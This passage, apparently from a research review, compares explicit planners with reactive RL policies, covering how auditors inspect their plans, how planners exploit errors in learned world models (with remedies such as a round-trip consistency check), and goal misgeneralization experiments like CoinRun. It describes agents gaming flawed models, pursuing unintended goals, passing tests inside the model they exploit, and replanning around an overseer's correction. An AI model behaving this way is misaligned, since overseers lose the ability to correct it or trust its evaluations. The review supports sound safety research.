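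The network's last layers favoured safe moves, which changed its answer. Of these puzzles, 87 per cent required a sacrifice, and the network usually made a quiet move instead. When the researchers altered a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network found the right move in 71.7 per cent of the puzzles, but it also failed some it had previously solved. An auditor who had read only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move in all 8,648 puzzles.

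Sandmann and colleagues also tested the full engine on these puzzles. With enough search, it recovered the winning moves, because the search tried them and found that they led to good positions. Explicit search can therefore prevent a learned habit from overriding a good plan, though more search is needed when the policy network initially rates that plan low.

DRC usually acts on its plan, but a single change to that plan usually doesn't last. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) could force the network onto a worse plan, but in most cases it formed and followed a better one as soon as they stopped intervening. This is desirable in a capable agent, but it is also a small example of how replanning can undo a correction that leaves the objective unchanged. It is similarly uncertain whether the plans that language models state in their written reasoning drive their behaviour.

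### How much work an audit takes

An auditor doesn't have to search for the components of an explicit planner. He et al. could replace MuZero's learned model with a perfect simulator, or remove the policy network's guidance, without understanding what either network represented. This showed them which component was limiting the agent. DRC has no separate model to replace, because its knowledge of how boxes move, its current plan and its preference between plans all involve the same channels.

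To find DRC's plan, researchers first had to guess which concepts it would use. They then trained probes on thousands of games, but the probes still gave a misleading picture of what caused the player's movements. Inspecting every channel by hand produced a more accurate account, which was feasible because the network has only 1.29 million parameters. Leela's policy network has 109 million. Researchers have good evidence that it looks ahead in selected puzzles, but no comparable account of how it chooses a move. An auditor could recover a world model from an agent's choices without looking inside the agent, as the theorem of Richens and colleagues allows, but that would not reveal whether the agent plans with that model.

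MuZero loses most of its advantage over DRC when an auditor wants to know what its hidden states mean, because those states need a decoder or probes just as DRC's activations do. DRC's path channels are now easier to read than MuZero's predictions for Breakout. An auditor of MuZero also has to separate possible states from impossible ones and work out how much each line of search contributed to the average.

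Developers may have to repeat some of this work whenever they retrain the agent. Schmidt and colleagues measured how well a linear map could convert the hidden states of one training run into those of another. The map accounted for 96 per cent of the variation for world2vec, 88 per cent for TD-MPC2 and only 43 per cent for Dreamer, so probes made for one copy of Dreamer might be of little use on another. For DRC, Taufeeque and colleagues devised an automatic method of labelling channels. It only partly reproduced their own labels, but it found the same kinds of channel in the four other networks.

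Designers of an explicit planner can reduce the auditor's work by training the world model to produce pictures. Guei and colleagues' results suggest that this need not make the agent much worse at its task, but designers would have to check that the pictures show the objects that matter, such as the ball in Breakout.

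## Experiments in which planners exploit errors in their own models

A planner's predictions can be readable but false. By the exploitability theorem, an imperfect model will almost always rank some pair of policies wrongly, but measuring how often a search ends on such a mistake requires experiments.

In the best-known early case, from 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a reactive policy to dodge fireballs entirely inside a learned model of a video game. The policy found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing, but the trick failed in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's errors harder to exploit by adding randomness to it. Later researchers trained an ensemble of several models, on the assumption that a plan that exploits an error in one will score badly in the others. They also kept rollouts short, so that errors had less time to build up. MOPO,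 a method from 2020, uses an approach known as pessimism, which lowers the imagined reward in proportion to the ensemble's uncertainty, as Zidan and colleagues describe. If an imagined step earns 1 point, the uncertainty is 0.3 and the penalty weight is 2, the step counts for 0.4.

### A longer search and a worse plan

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured what happens to a plan as the search continues. In their main test, Wall, an agent has to go through a door to get from one room to another. The world model, DINO-WM, encodes images as lists of features and predicts how actions will change those features. The planner uses the cross-entropy method to look for actions whose predicted result is closest to an image of the goal. At each iteration it samples 300 action sequences and keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest. Normally the agent would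 carry out only the final plan, but Tian and colleagues ran the plan from every iteration in a simulator.

The success rate over 148 problems peaked at 56 per cent after 11 iterations, then fell to 39 per cent after 30, while the predicted cost kept dropping. After 60 iterations the success rate was 28 per cent. By the thirtieth iteration, the search had found working plans for 122 of the problems but had replaced 64 of those plans with ones that failed. Wherever Tian and colleagues could compare the two, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

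They repeated the test on 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan in the same search had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent. The failure rate depended heavily on the task. With DINO-WM and the cross-entropy method, the final plan failed on 52 per cent of these problems on Wall but on none on PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, or on PointMaze, where it moves a ball through a maze.

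### Why the search selects errors

A plan's predicted cost is its true cost plus the model's error. A search for low predicted cost therefore keeps both good plans and plans whose cost the model underestimates. This is the selection effect described earlier for a critic with random errors, but repeated sampling makes it worse.

Suppose the routes in a delivery robot's first batch actually take between 40 and 200 seconds, and the model's errors are about 10 seconds. The route with the lowest predicted time will be one of the fastest. After a few iterations, all the routes take between 40 and 45 seconds, so the errors determine which one has the lowest predicted time. If one route goes through a locked gate that the model shows as open, and its predicted time is 30 seconds, the planner will choose it and draw the next batch around it, so most of the new routes will go through the gate too.

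Tian and colleagues measured this shift on Wall by executing 50 candidates from a single iteration. On average, 85 per cent of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates was also present in their true costs at iteration 10, but only 44 per cent was at iteration 20. If the prediction errors are independent of the true costs, the variance of the errors was less than a fifth of the variance of the true costs at iteration 10, but exceeded it at iteration 20.

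Testing a world model on ordinary data may not reveal the errors a planner will exploit. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* points out that the optimizer can lower the predicted cost while moving away from the actions and rollouts in the training data. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that a planner's loss depends on the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans it considers, so a model with a low average error can still be bad for planning.

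Limiting the agent to actions within the range of the training data helps only partly. On Wall, this raised the final success rate from 39 to 52 per cent. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, it slightly lowered success. Only 3 per cent of the planned actions on Cube were out of range before the limit, and the planner had combined in-range actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

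### What an inspector would see

The most important result for auditing is that the model's own predictions barely distinguish failing plans from sound ones. On problems that the search had already solved, Tian and colleagues tested whether various scores could separate plans that still worked from plans that had gone wrong. They used AUROC, the probability that a score correctly ranks a randomly chosen failing plan against a randomly chosen working one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

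The predicted cost had an AUROC of 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example, which should be large for an unrealistic prediction, had AUROCs of 0.47 and 0.46. The best of several other novelty measures reached 0.56 and 0.63. Scores based on the planned actions, such as the size of the largest action, reached at most 0.63.

A better decoder would not solve this. On Wall, the predicted end state of all but one of the failing plans was as close to the training data as a real image is. An inspector looking at a perfect picture of such a prediction would probably see an ordinary scene with the agent at its goal, without the blur that could warn of impossible positions in MuZero's Gomoku search.

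Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, found much the same on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They scored each executed plan by the distance from its final state to the goal, first using the real final state and then the predicted one. The score distinguished successful plans from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.94 using real final states, but only 0.54 using predicted ones. When they compared a successful plan with a failed one on the same task, the successful plan had the better predicted score only 25 per cent of the time, so an inspector choosing between the two would have done better to pick the plan with the worse predicted score.

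An overseer can still catch many of these errors by comparing predictions with what happens when the agent acts. Planners use the same feedback when they replan. With replanning and each search stopped after 10 iterations, the unmodified planner solved 88 per cent of the Wall problems. But replanning can't undo an irreversible action, and it can hide how unreliable the planner's scores are. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, found that a planner with replanning succeeded in 91 per cent of PointMaze episodes. When they executed every candidate from the last round of a single search, the top-scored one succeeded 76 per cent of the time and a random one 77 per cent. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that a planner's scores are a sound reason for preferring one plan to another.

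### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues' remedy, which they call the round-trip check, tests whether a plan's actions are consistent with its predicted states. They train a small network to infer the agent's action from two successive states. During the search, this network infers actions from the predicted states, and the planner adds a penalty for any mismatch with the actions it planned.

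The world models in the study predict one state for every five actions, so the network can't recover each action separately. An agent that moves three units right and one left ends up in the same place as one that moves one unit right twice. The states before and after show only the total movement, so the check compares totals. On TwoRoom, another task with two rooms and a door, a network trained to recover the totals explained 96 per cent of their variation, while one trained to recover individual actions did no better than guessing the average. An earlier method, ACID, was designed to recover individual actions. When Tian and colleagues applied that approach to Wall, success rose only to 64 per cent.

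The table shows the seven combinations in which the planner had lost many solved problems. MPPI is a planner that averages candidate plans, giving more weight to those with lower predicted cost. The table reports its losses for the average plan and its success rates for a sampled plan.

| World model and task | Planner | Solved problems lost | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
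| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher | Cross-entropy | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 14% | 71% | 75% |

The check needs the world model's training data, including the recorded actions, but the world model doesn't have to be retrained. Training the extra network took 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 for Cube, and the network added 0.2 and 3.1 per cent respectively to the planning time. Tian and colleagues also used about 50 separate problems per task to choose the size of the penalty. The method suits tasks in which successive actions add up, which probably explains the small gain on Reacher, where the actions are torques on a robot arm's joints. None of the six planners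 that had lost few problems gained significantly, and one fell from 67 to 52 per cent, so it makes sense to measure the losses first and use the check only where they are large.

Tian and colleagues used the check to rank candidate plans within one search. Deciding whether a particular plan will work is harder, so an auditor shouldn't rely on the check for that. A search may also exploit the check's errors. On Wall, doubling the search to 60 iterations cut the success rate with the check from 76 to 65 per cent.

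### Mislabelled training data

Tian and colleagues traced the large losses on Wall to a fault in the released training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for every unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. DINO-WM learned both rates, so it predicted only half the change in position that an action would cause. In the failing plans, the planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. The model's error on validation data looked normal.

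Correcting the positions and fine-tuning the model raised success from 39 to 82 per cent, slightly more than the round-trip check achieved without correction. The share of solved problems that were lost fell from 52 to 5 per cent. Wall's numbers are therefore unusually bad and shouldn't be taken as typical of learned models. But the search found a fault that ordinary validation had missed, and most developers won't know in advance which of their labels are wrong.

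On Wall, an ensemble did worse than the check. Tian and colleagues penalized disagreement among the released predictor and four retrained ones, which raised success to 61 per cent. Models trained on the same wrong labels would probably make the same mistake, and a penalty on disagreement can't detect an error that all the models make.

### Failures with other causes

Planners also fail because their search never tries a good plan. Jia and colleagues separated the two causes by using the planner's model to score known solutions to tasks. If the known solution scores better than every plan the search tried, more search might help. If a failing plan scores as well or better, the scoring is at fault.

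In 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures on PushT, the known solution scored better than the plan the search found, so the search caused most of the failures. On Metaworld, the scoring caused all 67. A search four times larger raised DINO-WM's successes on PushT from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, it lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but DINO-WM's successes went from 45 to 43. JEPA-WM's rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.

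The mix of causes behind a planner's failures can change even when the task and the planner stay the same. Jia and colleagues stored DINO-WM's predictor at lower numerical precision, as engineers often do to save computation. The share of PushT failures caused by bad scoring rose from 22 per cent at full precision to 80 per cent at six bits. An overseer who had approved the full-precision planner would need to test the lower-precision version again.

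A perfect world model would not remove the search failures. *IMWM* (2026) replaced a learned model with the true dynamics of the environment and found that the planner barely improved. Some scoring failures also come from the objective rather than from model exploitation. Zhang and Li rescored each candidate in the last round using the states it actually reached. This removed most of the ranking errors on PointMaze but few on PushT. On PushT, the distance between image features was itself a poor measure of success, so a more accurate model would not help much.

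Zhang and Li found that, with a single plan and no replanning, a larger search raised DINO-WM's success on Wall from 16 to 65 per cent. This does not necessarily contradict the results of Tian and colleagues, because Zhang and Li compared only two settings, 5 rounds of 64 candidates and 30 rounds of 300, and could not have seen a peak in between. They also used a different trained copy of DINO-WM. Together, the two studies suggest that some search is usually much better than very little, and that the point at which more search becomes harmful depends on the model.

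### Retraining the world model

A second remedy is to let the planner make its mistakes in a simulator, record what happens, and retrain the model on the results. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues tried this in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025). Their planner calculates how a small change to each action would alter the predicted distance to the goal, adjusts all the actions accordingly, and repeats. This takes much less time than the cross-entropy method, which samples candidate plans, but the model's errors can lead the planner directly to a plan that works only in the model.

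Retraining on the planner's own trajectories helped on only one of three tasks. Agrawal and colleagues had more success with adversarial training. For each recorded step, they slightly changed the encoded state and the action in the direction that most increased the model's prediction error, then trained the model to still predict the correct next state. Adversarial training of this kind doesn't require a simulator. The table gives success rates with replanning.

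| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After retraining on its own trajectories | After adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |

Agrawal and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the predicted cost. In the original model, small changes to the actions could make the cost rise and fall sharply, which created many false low points. Adversarial training smoothed most of these out, while retraining on the planner's trajectories left them almost unchanged. Adversarial training with changes that were too large made planning worse. Replanning may also have hidden some bad plans, so the results don't show how often a single search still produces a bad plan.

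They also reported that the cross-entropy method had almost no gap between predicted and real outcomes on PointMaze. Tian and colleagues likewise found that DINO-WM lost none of the problems it had solved on that task. These results can be reconciled with the losses on Wall if a planner can be reliable on one task and exploit its model on another.

### Policies trained inside a world model

A reactive policy, which does not search at run time, can still learn to exploit errors in a world model during training, as Ha and Schmidhuber's agent did. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies inside a video model and compared the policies' success there with their success in LIBERO, the simulated benchmark that the video model was meant to imitate. Success in the video model kept rising while success in LIBERO lagged. The gap narrowed after the researchers retrained the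 video model on recordings of the partly trained policy.

The source of the new recordings mattered more than their number. With 1,500 recordings of the original policy, the final success rate averaged 75.8 per cent over two groups of tasks. Adding 1,000 recordings of the same policy raised it to 77.5 per cent, while adding 1,000 recordings of the partly trained policy instead raised it to 82.5 per cent. Starting some imagined rollouts close to the critical moments of a task also helped, because the model had fewer steps in which to make errors. Without these starting points, the success rate was 79.7 per cent.

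Retraining on an agent's own behaviour thus worked better here than for the gradient planner. One possible reason is that a policy changes gradually, so recent recordings cover most of what it will do next, whereas a planner starts a new search at every decision and can reach an error that no recording covers.

Exploitation during training doesn't always do harm. In *PlayWorld*, some policies learned actions that earned high rewards in the model but made no sense in reality. These policies often still worked well on the real robot, probably because the situations in which they had learned to exploit the model never came up. With longer training, however, real success could fall while imagined success rose, so the paper recommends using trials on the real robot to decide when to stop. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead uses a separate model to estimate how unreliable each imagined rollout is, and reduces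 the influence of the least reliable ones on training.

Real trials are important because a policy that has learned to exploit errors in a world model will also score well when an overseer tests it in that model. Outsiders can also manipulate world models deliberately, and *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther et al., 2026) shows that this can affect planning, training and evaluation.

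As with other loopholes, a reactive policy learns this kind of exploitation before deployment, so an overseer can look for it by testing the finished policy on real tasks. A test of a planner, however, applies only to the search settings tested. On Wall, an overseer who approved the planner at 11 iterations would have measured 56 per cent success. If an engineer had later allowed 60 iterations to improve the plans, success would have fallen by half.

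Acting without the world model can work better or worse than planning with it, depending on the task. On Metaworld, Jia and colleagues averaged the actions from the 30 most relevant demonstrations and executed the result without using the model. This solved 127 of 168 new tasks, compared with at most 87 when they used the model to choose among the same demonstrations. A reactive policy trained on the demonstrations did about as well as averaging. On PushT, where the model was more reliable, the same kind of reactive policy solved 41 of 96 problems, while the planner with DINO-WM solved 62.

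## Experiments on new tasks and unintended goals

The planners in those experiments mostly worked on tasks like the ones in their training data. When the situation changes, an agent may lose the ability to do anything useful, or it may stay capable but pursue the wrong goal. Supporters of planning expect planners to do better on both counts, because a world model should remain useful when the task changes and because designers can specify the objective separately. Researchers have tested the first expectation several times, but almost all the evidence on the second comes from agents without an explicit world model.

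As the two levers showed, a planner with a separate objective should adapt at once to a changed reward, but not to changed dynamics (the rules for what happens when the agent acts). Many experiments change neither and only give the agent a new layout, such as an unfamiliar maze where walls still block movement and coins still earn points.

### How much search helps MuZero

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jessica Hamrick and colleagues measured how much MuZero gains from each use of search. MuZero uses search to work out what its policy network should learn, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions after training. The researchers removed these uses in different combinations on eight tasks, including Go, Sokoban, two Atari games and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body. In the table, an untrained network scores 0 and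 the full agent scores 100.

| Where MuZero used a full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead in training) | 46.7 |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| Only to work out what the policy network should learn | 68.5 |
| For both of these, but not after training | 90.3 |
| For both of these and after training | 100 |

An agent that trained with search and then acted without it, as a reactive policy, kept about 90 per cent of the full score. The agent benefited strongly from search after training only in Go and in Acrobot, a task in which it swings up a two-part pendulum. On the other tasks, a designer could switch the search off with little loss of performance.

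More search after training did not help much either. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator raised the median score by only about 2 points.

The value network seems to have been the limit. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action without guidance from the policy network. Performance collapsed even with the perfect simulator. In Sokoban, which has five possible actions, a five-step search tries each action once and takes the one with the highest estimated value. This did much worse than the policy network alone. The value network had seen few of the positions that follow unlikely actions, so some of its highest estimates were wrong.

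They also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores fell sharply. With the perfect simulator, search helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but scores levelled off well below those of an agent trained on the test mazes. A planner in a new maze still depends on its value and policy networks. The paper points out that if those networks work well in the new maze, it is unclear whether the agent needs a model at all.

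### New layouts and new rewards

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) compared MuZero with a model-free agent more fairly. Their model-free agent used Q-learning, which learns a value for each action, and had the same code, network architecture and memory of past experience as MuZero. Both agents trained on 500 levels of each game in Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate their own levels, and then played new levels. Both also trained on 10 or 45 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and then attempted tasks with different rewards, without further training.

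| Test | Q-learning | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen, new levels (maximum 1) | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Meta-World, the 10 training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% |
| Meta-World, new tasks after those 10 | 6.8% | 26.5% |
| Meta-World, the 45 training tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% |
| Meta-World, new tasks after those 45 | 10.8% | 17.7% |

MuZero did better on every test, but planning accounts for only part of its lead. Learning a world model without using it to plan raised the Q-learning agent's Procgen score from 0.36 to 0.45. Most of the difference therefore came from what a network learns by making predictions. Also training MuZero to predict its own future hidden states raised its score to 0.64, but extra training objectives of this kind did not help with new rewards.

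Some of MuZero's lead on the new robot tasks also reflects greater general skill. After 45 training tasks, MuZero's success rate on new tasks was 23 per cent of its rate on the training tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the Q-learning agent. The gap was wider after 10 training tasks, at 27 per cent for MuZero and 8 per cent for the Q-learning agent. After both agents practised the new tasks, MuZero finished ahead in the 10-task version, by 94.1 to 80.1 per cent, and slightly behind in the 45-task version, by 76.7 to 78.1 per cent.

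These results provide little evidence about the advantage in the lever example, because MuZero still scored plans with reward and value networks trained on the old tasks. Anand and colleagues suspected two further causes of its weak results on new tasks: the training data covered too little of the environment, and a model trained only to predict reward may not learn about parts of the environment that didn't matter for the old tasks.

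### Familiar parts in new combinations

Newer planners often take their goal as an input, so a designer can change it without retraining. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with current world models. They made eight variants of four common tasks, with different goals but the same physics. A planner should have its clearest advantage on these variants, since only the goal has changed.

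One of the original tasks is PushT, where the training data come from experts who head for the T-shaped block and push it. In the variant Avoid-T, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block. Nam and colleagues checked statistically that every position, angle and action in the variants was individually familiar from training, and that only the combinations were rare, such as moving away from the block while far from it.

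The experiments used five world models trained on the original tasks, each paired with the same kind of planner. Some of the models, including DINO-WM and LeWM, predict abstract features, and the others generate images. All five had trouble with the new combinations. A model trained on PushT did badly on Avoid-T, even though that task requires only moving around an empty part of the table.

One reason is that a model can predict expert recordings accurately while ignoring the agent's actions. Suppose a delivery robot always turns left at a certain junction in its training data. A model that always predicts "left corridor" there, whatever the action, makes no errors on the data. When a new goal lies to the right and the planner uses the model to simulate a right turn, the model still predicts the left corridor. Nam and colleagues tested for this by keeping the state fixed and substituting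 other actions. Predictions changed less in regions where the experts' goal had strongly constrained their actions.

To test whether the problem was interpreting images or predicting movement, they trained further models on the true positions of the objects. Planners using these models did as well as before, or better, on variants that needed only free movement, but worse on every variant that involved handling an object, such as pulling a peg out of a slot instead of inserting it. Prediction errors on those variants were often ten to a thousand times larger. So the failure on Avoid-T came from interpreting the images, but contact between objects is hard to predict in new combinations even with perfect perception.

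Low prediction error was an unreliable sign of success. In a variant of TwoRoom, the agent had to follow a set route instead of going through the door. The image-based models predicted this route more accurately than the original task, yet planning with them succeeded less often. This was probably because distances between the models' hidden states did not match real distances well enough for the planner to identify which plan came closest to the goal.

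This limits how much an overseer can correct a planner by editing its goal. The edit takes effect immediately, but it sends the planner into situations where its model may be least accurate and where the planner may also exploit the model's errors. *AnyGoal* did not include reactive policies, so it does not show that they would adapt better. A policy trained only to push the block would have no way to accept the new goal.

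None of these three studies changed the rules of the environment, so they don't show how planners and reactive policies compare when a change such as a disconnected lever makes the world model out of date.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent that copes with a new situation may still pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places.

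The agents still crossed the levels skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end. In training, getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

The same thing happened in other games:

- **Cheese in a maze.** Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
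- **Colour or shape.** Agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.
- **Keys and chests.** Agents earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

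Observers could call almost any failure the pursuit of some other goal, so Langosco and colleagues proposed a test. It compares the probability of the agent's path if the agent were pursuing some reward with the path's probability under a policy with no goal. A low score counts as goal misgeneralization only if the first probability is higher. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed. For an agent that had memorized a route and got lost when it started elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. The calculation is impractical in large environments, so for games like CoinRun the researchers relied on watching the agents.

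Agents went for the coin far more often when it was randomly placed in just 2 per cent of the CoinRun training levels. The cheese maze required more variety in training, and agents kept favouring the corner until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Langosco and colleagues showed that a reactive agent can learn the wrong goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether an overseer could predict which goal an agent will learn. They used PPO to train 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve agents trained on one target, such as a red cross, and the other 96 trained on one target and then on a second. The researchers then ran each agent 100 times in each of 276 test environments, one for every possible pair of 24 objects. The objects included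 a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on.

The agents mostly behaved consistently when two objects were present, although nothing in training required it. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating, and predicted choices from the difference between scores. The agent should choose an object 73 per cent of the time if its score is 1 higher than the other's, and 88 per cent of the time if it is 2 higher. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the data. For 89.7 per cent of the pairs they had left out, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

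Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, so an agent trained to find red crosses was more likely to pursue a blue cross than a red ring. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even when the two targets had nothing in common. If the targets shared a feature, such as being red, the agent came to value that feature more and learned much less about the second target's new feature. In that case, reversing the order of the two stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

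This suggests that retraining may not fully correct a reactive policy. The agent may learn the new goal and perform well in tests while keeping some of its tendency to pursue the old one. The same could happen to a planner given a new objective if it uses a value or policy network that hasn't been retrained.

Overseers may also be able to forecast the goals of a reactive policy, even though it displays no plan. Brown and Young represented an agent's preferences by a few numbers and simulated how each stage of training would change them. Using only the training history, their method predicted with good accuracy what agents would prefer in new mazes, including agents with kinds of training history not used to fit it. However, the mazes were only eight squares wide, and it is far from certain that so few numbers would describe an agent with a wider range of possible goals.

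### Training on the levels that matter

If rare levels can separate the intended goal from its substitute, training should concentrate on them, but designers often don't know which levels those are. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proposed finding these levels by measuring regret, which is the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score.

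Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 995 of 1,000 training levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages at least 0.995. If training typically stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it could produce this mouse. Minimax-regret training instead uses the mixture of levels that makes the mouse's regret largest. Here that mixture consists of the five levels where the cheese is elsewhere. The mouse scores a full point below the best possible on each of them, so it can reduce its regret only by learning to go to the cheese.

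Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent with the wrong goal can pass ordinary training if the levels that would reveal that goal are rare enough. They also proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum will score close to the best possible on any mixture of levels, including the ones it meets after training.

In practice, nobody can calculate the worst mixture exactly. The researchers used methods that store levels on which the agent's regret seems high and train on those more often. One method, ACCEL, also creates new levels by making small changes to stored ones. The researchers compared these methods with ordinary random sampling in three grid games.

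With random sampling, about 10 per cent of levels had to be revealing for agents to learn the right goal in two of the games, and about 1 per cent in the third, so the 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun doesn't apply to every game. The regret-based methods usually needed fewer revealing levels. When ACCEL used exact regret, calculated by a program that solved each level, agents learned the right goal in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing.

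Regret can rarely be calculated exactly, and estimates of it can mislead. The practical estimate treated the agent's highest score so far on a level as the best possible score. In a game with keys and chests, agents seldom got a high score by chance on the levels with few chests, so their estimated regret there was low, as if they had little left to learn. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random sampling.

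The method also assumes that designers can generate the revealing levels and that the reward is correct in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a simulator or a learned world model could supply a wide range of levels. However, a learned model may be least reliable in the rare situations the method is meant to find.

### Where the wrong goal would be in a planner

All the agents in these three studies of goals were trained with PPO, a model-free method, and none had an explicit world model or search. Some may have planned internally, but the studies did not test for this. Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralization doesn't require internal planning.

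Nobody seems to have published a test of goal misgeneralization that compares a planner with a matched reactive policy. This is a serious gap because the claim that planners are less likely to pursue unintended goals depends on that comparison. Anand and colleagues came close unintentionally when they trained MuZero on Procgen games, which include CoinRun. But their test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, with the coin always at the end, so we can't tell from MuZero's score whether it was pursuing the coin or the wall.

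*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that, in planners that propose targets and then work out how to reach them, a component that rejects bad targets should reduce goal misgeneralization. It also argues that judging more accurately which targets are reachable should reduce both wrong goals and loss of skill. However, the work was designed to reduce mistaken beliefs about targets, and it connects this to goal misgeneralization only in discussion.

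Without a direct test, the best guide is to ask which part of a planner could learn "go to the wall" instead of "get the coin". One candidate is the reward model, which may predict 10 points for touching the wall if it learns from levels where the coin is always beside the wall. The planner will then go to the wall, and a better world model will only make it reach the wall more reliably.

The value model can cause the same failure even if the reward model is right. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the coin is eight steps away on a ledge, and the end wall is four steps away in the other direction. The planner correctly predicts 10 points for the coin, which discounting reduces to 9.3. But its value model estimates that standing at the wall is worth 10, because in training the agent was always about to collect the coin there. Discounting over four steps reduces this to 9.6, so the planner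 goes to the wall. A search that continued past the wall and counted only predicted rewards would find nothing there and choose the coin. More search can therefore correct for a wrong value model but not for a wrong reward model.

Langosco and colleagues found this kind of error in the value networks, or critics, of their CoinRun agents. They compared the critics' estimates for 950 images with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no significant difference.

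They also found that the critic was a poor guide to the agent's behaviour. They made the end wall passable. The critic had learned to value the wall and gave its highest estimate just before it, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there. But the policy had learned to move right, and in all 114 cases in which an agent reached the wall, it kept going right.

This suggests an advantage for planners. In a PPO agent, the critic helps train the policy but plays no part in choosing actions afterwards, so an auditor can read the critic correctly and still predict the wrong behaviour. In a planner that ranks its options by a value model, the auditor can read the model that determines the choice. An auditor could show the model a level with the coin in the middle, see that the coin adds nothing to the value estimate, and predict the failure before the agent moves. This is an inference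 from how planners work, and it would be weaker for MuZero, whose policy network also steers the search and could have learned on its own to move right.

### When designers supply the goal

Designers can avoid the risk of a reward model learning the wrong goal by writing the objective themselves or giving the planner a picture of the goal. The planner can still go wrong if the objective doesn't express what the designers want, or if the planner can't recognize the goal when a plan reaches it. For example, a hand-written objective that rewards closeness to the coin still requires a way to locate the coin. A detector trained on levels where the coin is always beside the wall may output the wall's position instead, and the planner will then go to the wall even though the objective is correct.

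Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) found a fault of this kind by accident in *Dueling World Models*. Their agent had to reach a goal square in a 13-by-13 grid divided into four connected rooms. The planner used a world model that predicts hidden states to search for actions that would end at the goal. The planner never reached the goal, although the model predicted the results of actions almost perfectly and a probe could read the agent's position from the model's hidden states.

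The cause was the training data, in which each episode ended as soon as the agent touched the goal. In 200,000 recorded steps, the agent never started from the goal square, so the network that converts observations into hidden states never learned to represent an agent there. When the researchers decoded its representation of that state, the position was wrong by 10.5 squares, compared with about 0.005 for every other square. Because the model did not represent the agent at the goal correctly, no imagined plan could end there.

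Li and colleagues then let the agent walk through the goal while collecting data, without ending the episode. Success rose from 0 to 100 per cent in every training run, while the usual measures of prediction stayed the same. Those measures could not have revealed the fault because they tested the model only on states like those in its data.

This is a goal failure in a planner whose designers had specified the goal correctly. It isn't clearly goal misgeneralization, because we can't tell from the success rate whether the agent purposefully went to the wrong square or just wandered. Decoding the planner's representation of its goal and comparing it with the intended square would have easily exposed the fault before the agent took a step.

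## Experiments that use a world model to catch or correct unsafe behaviour

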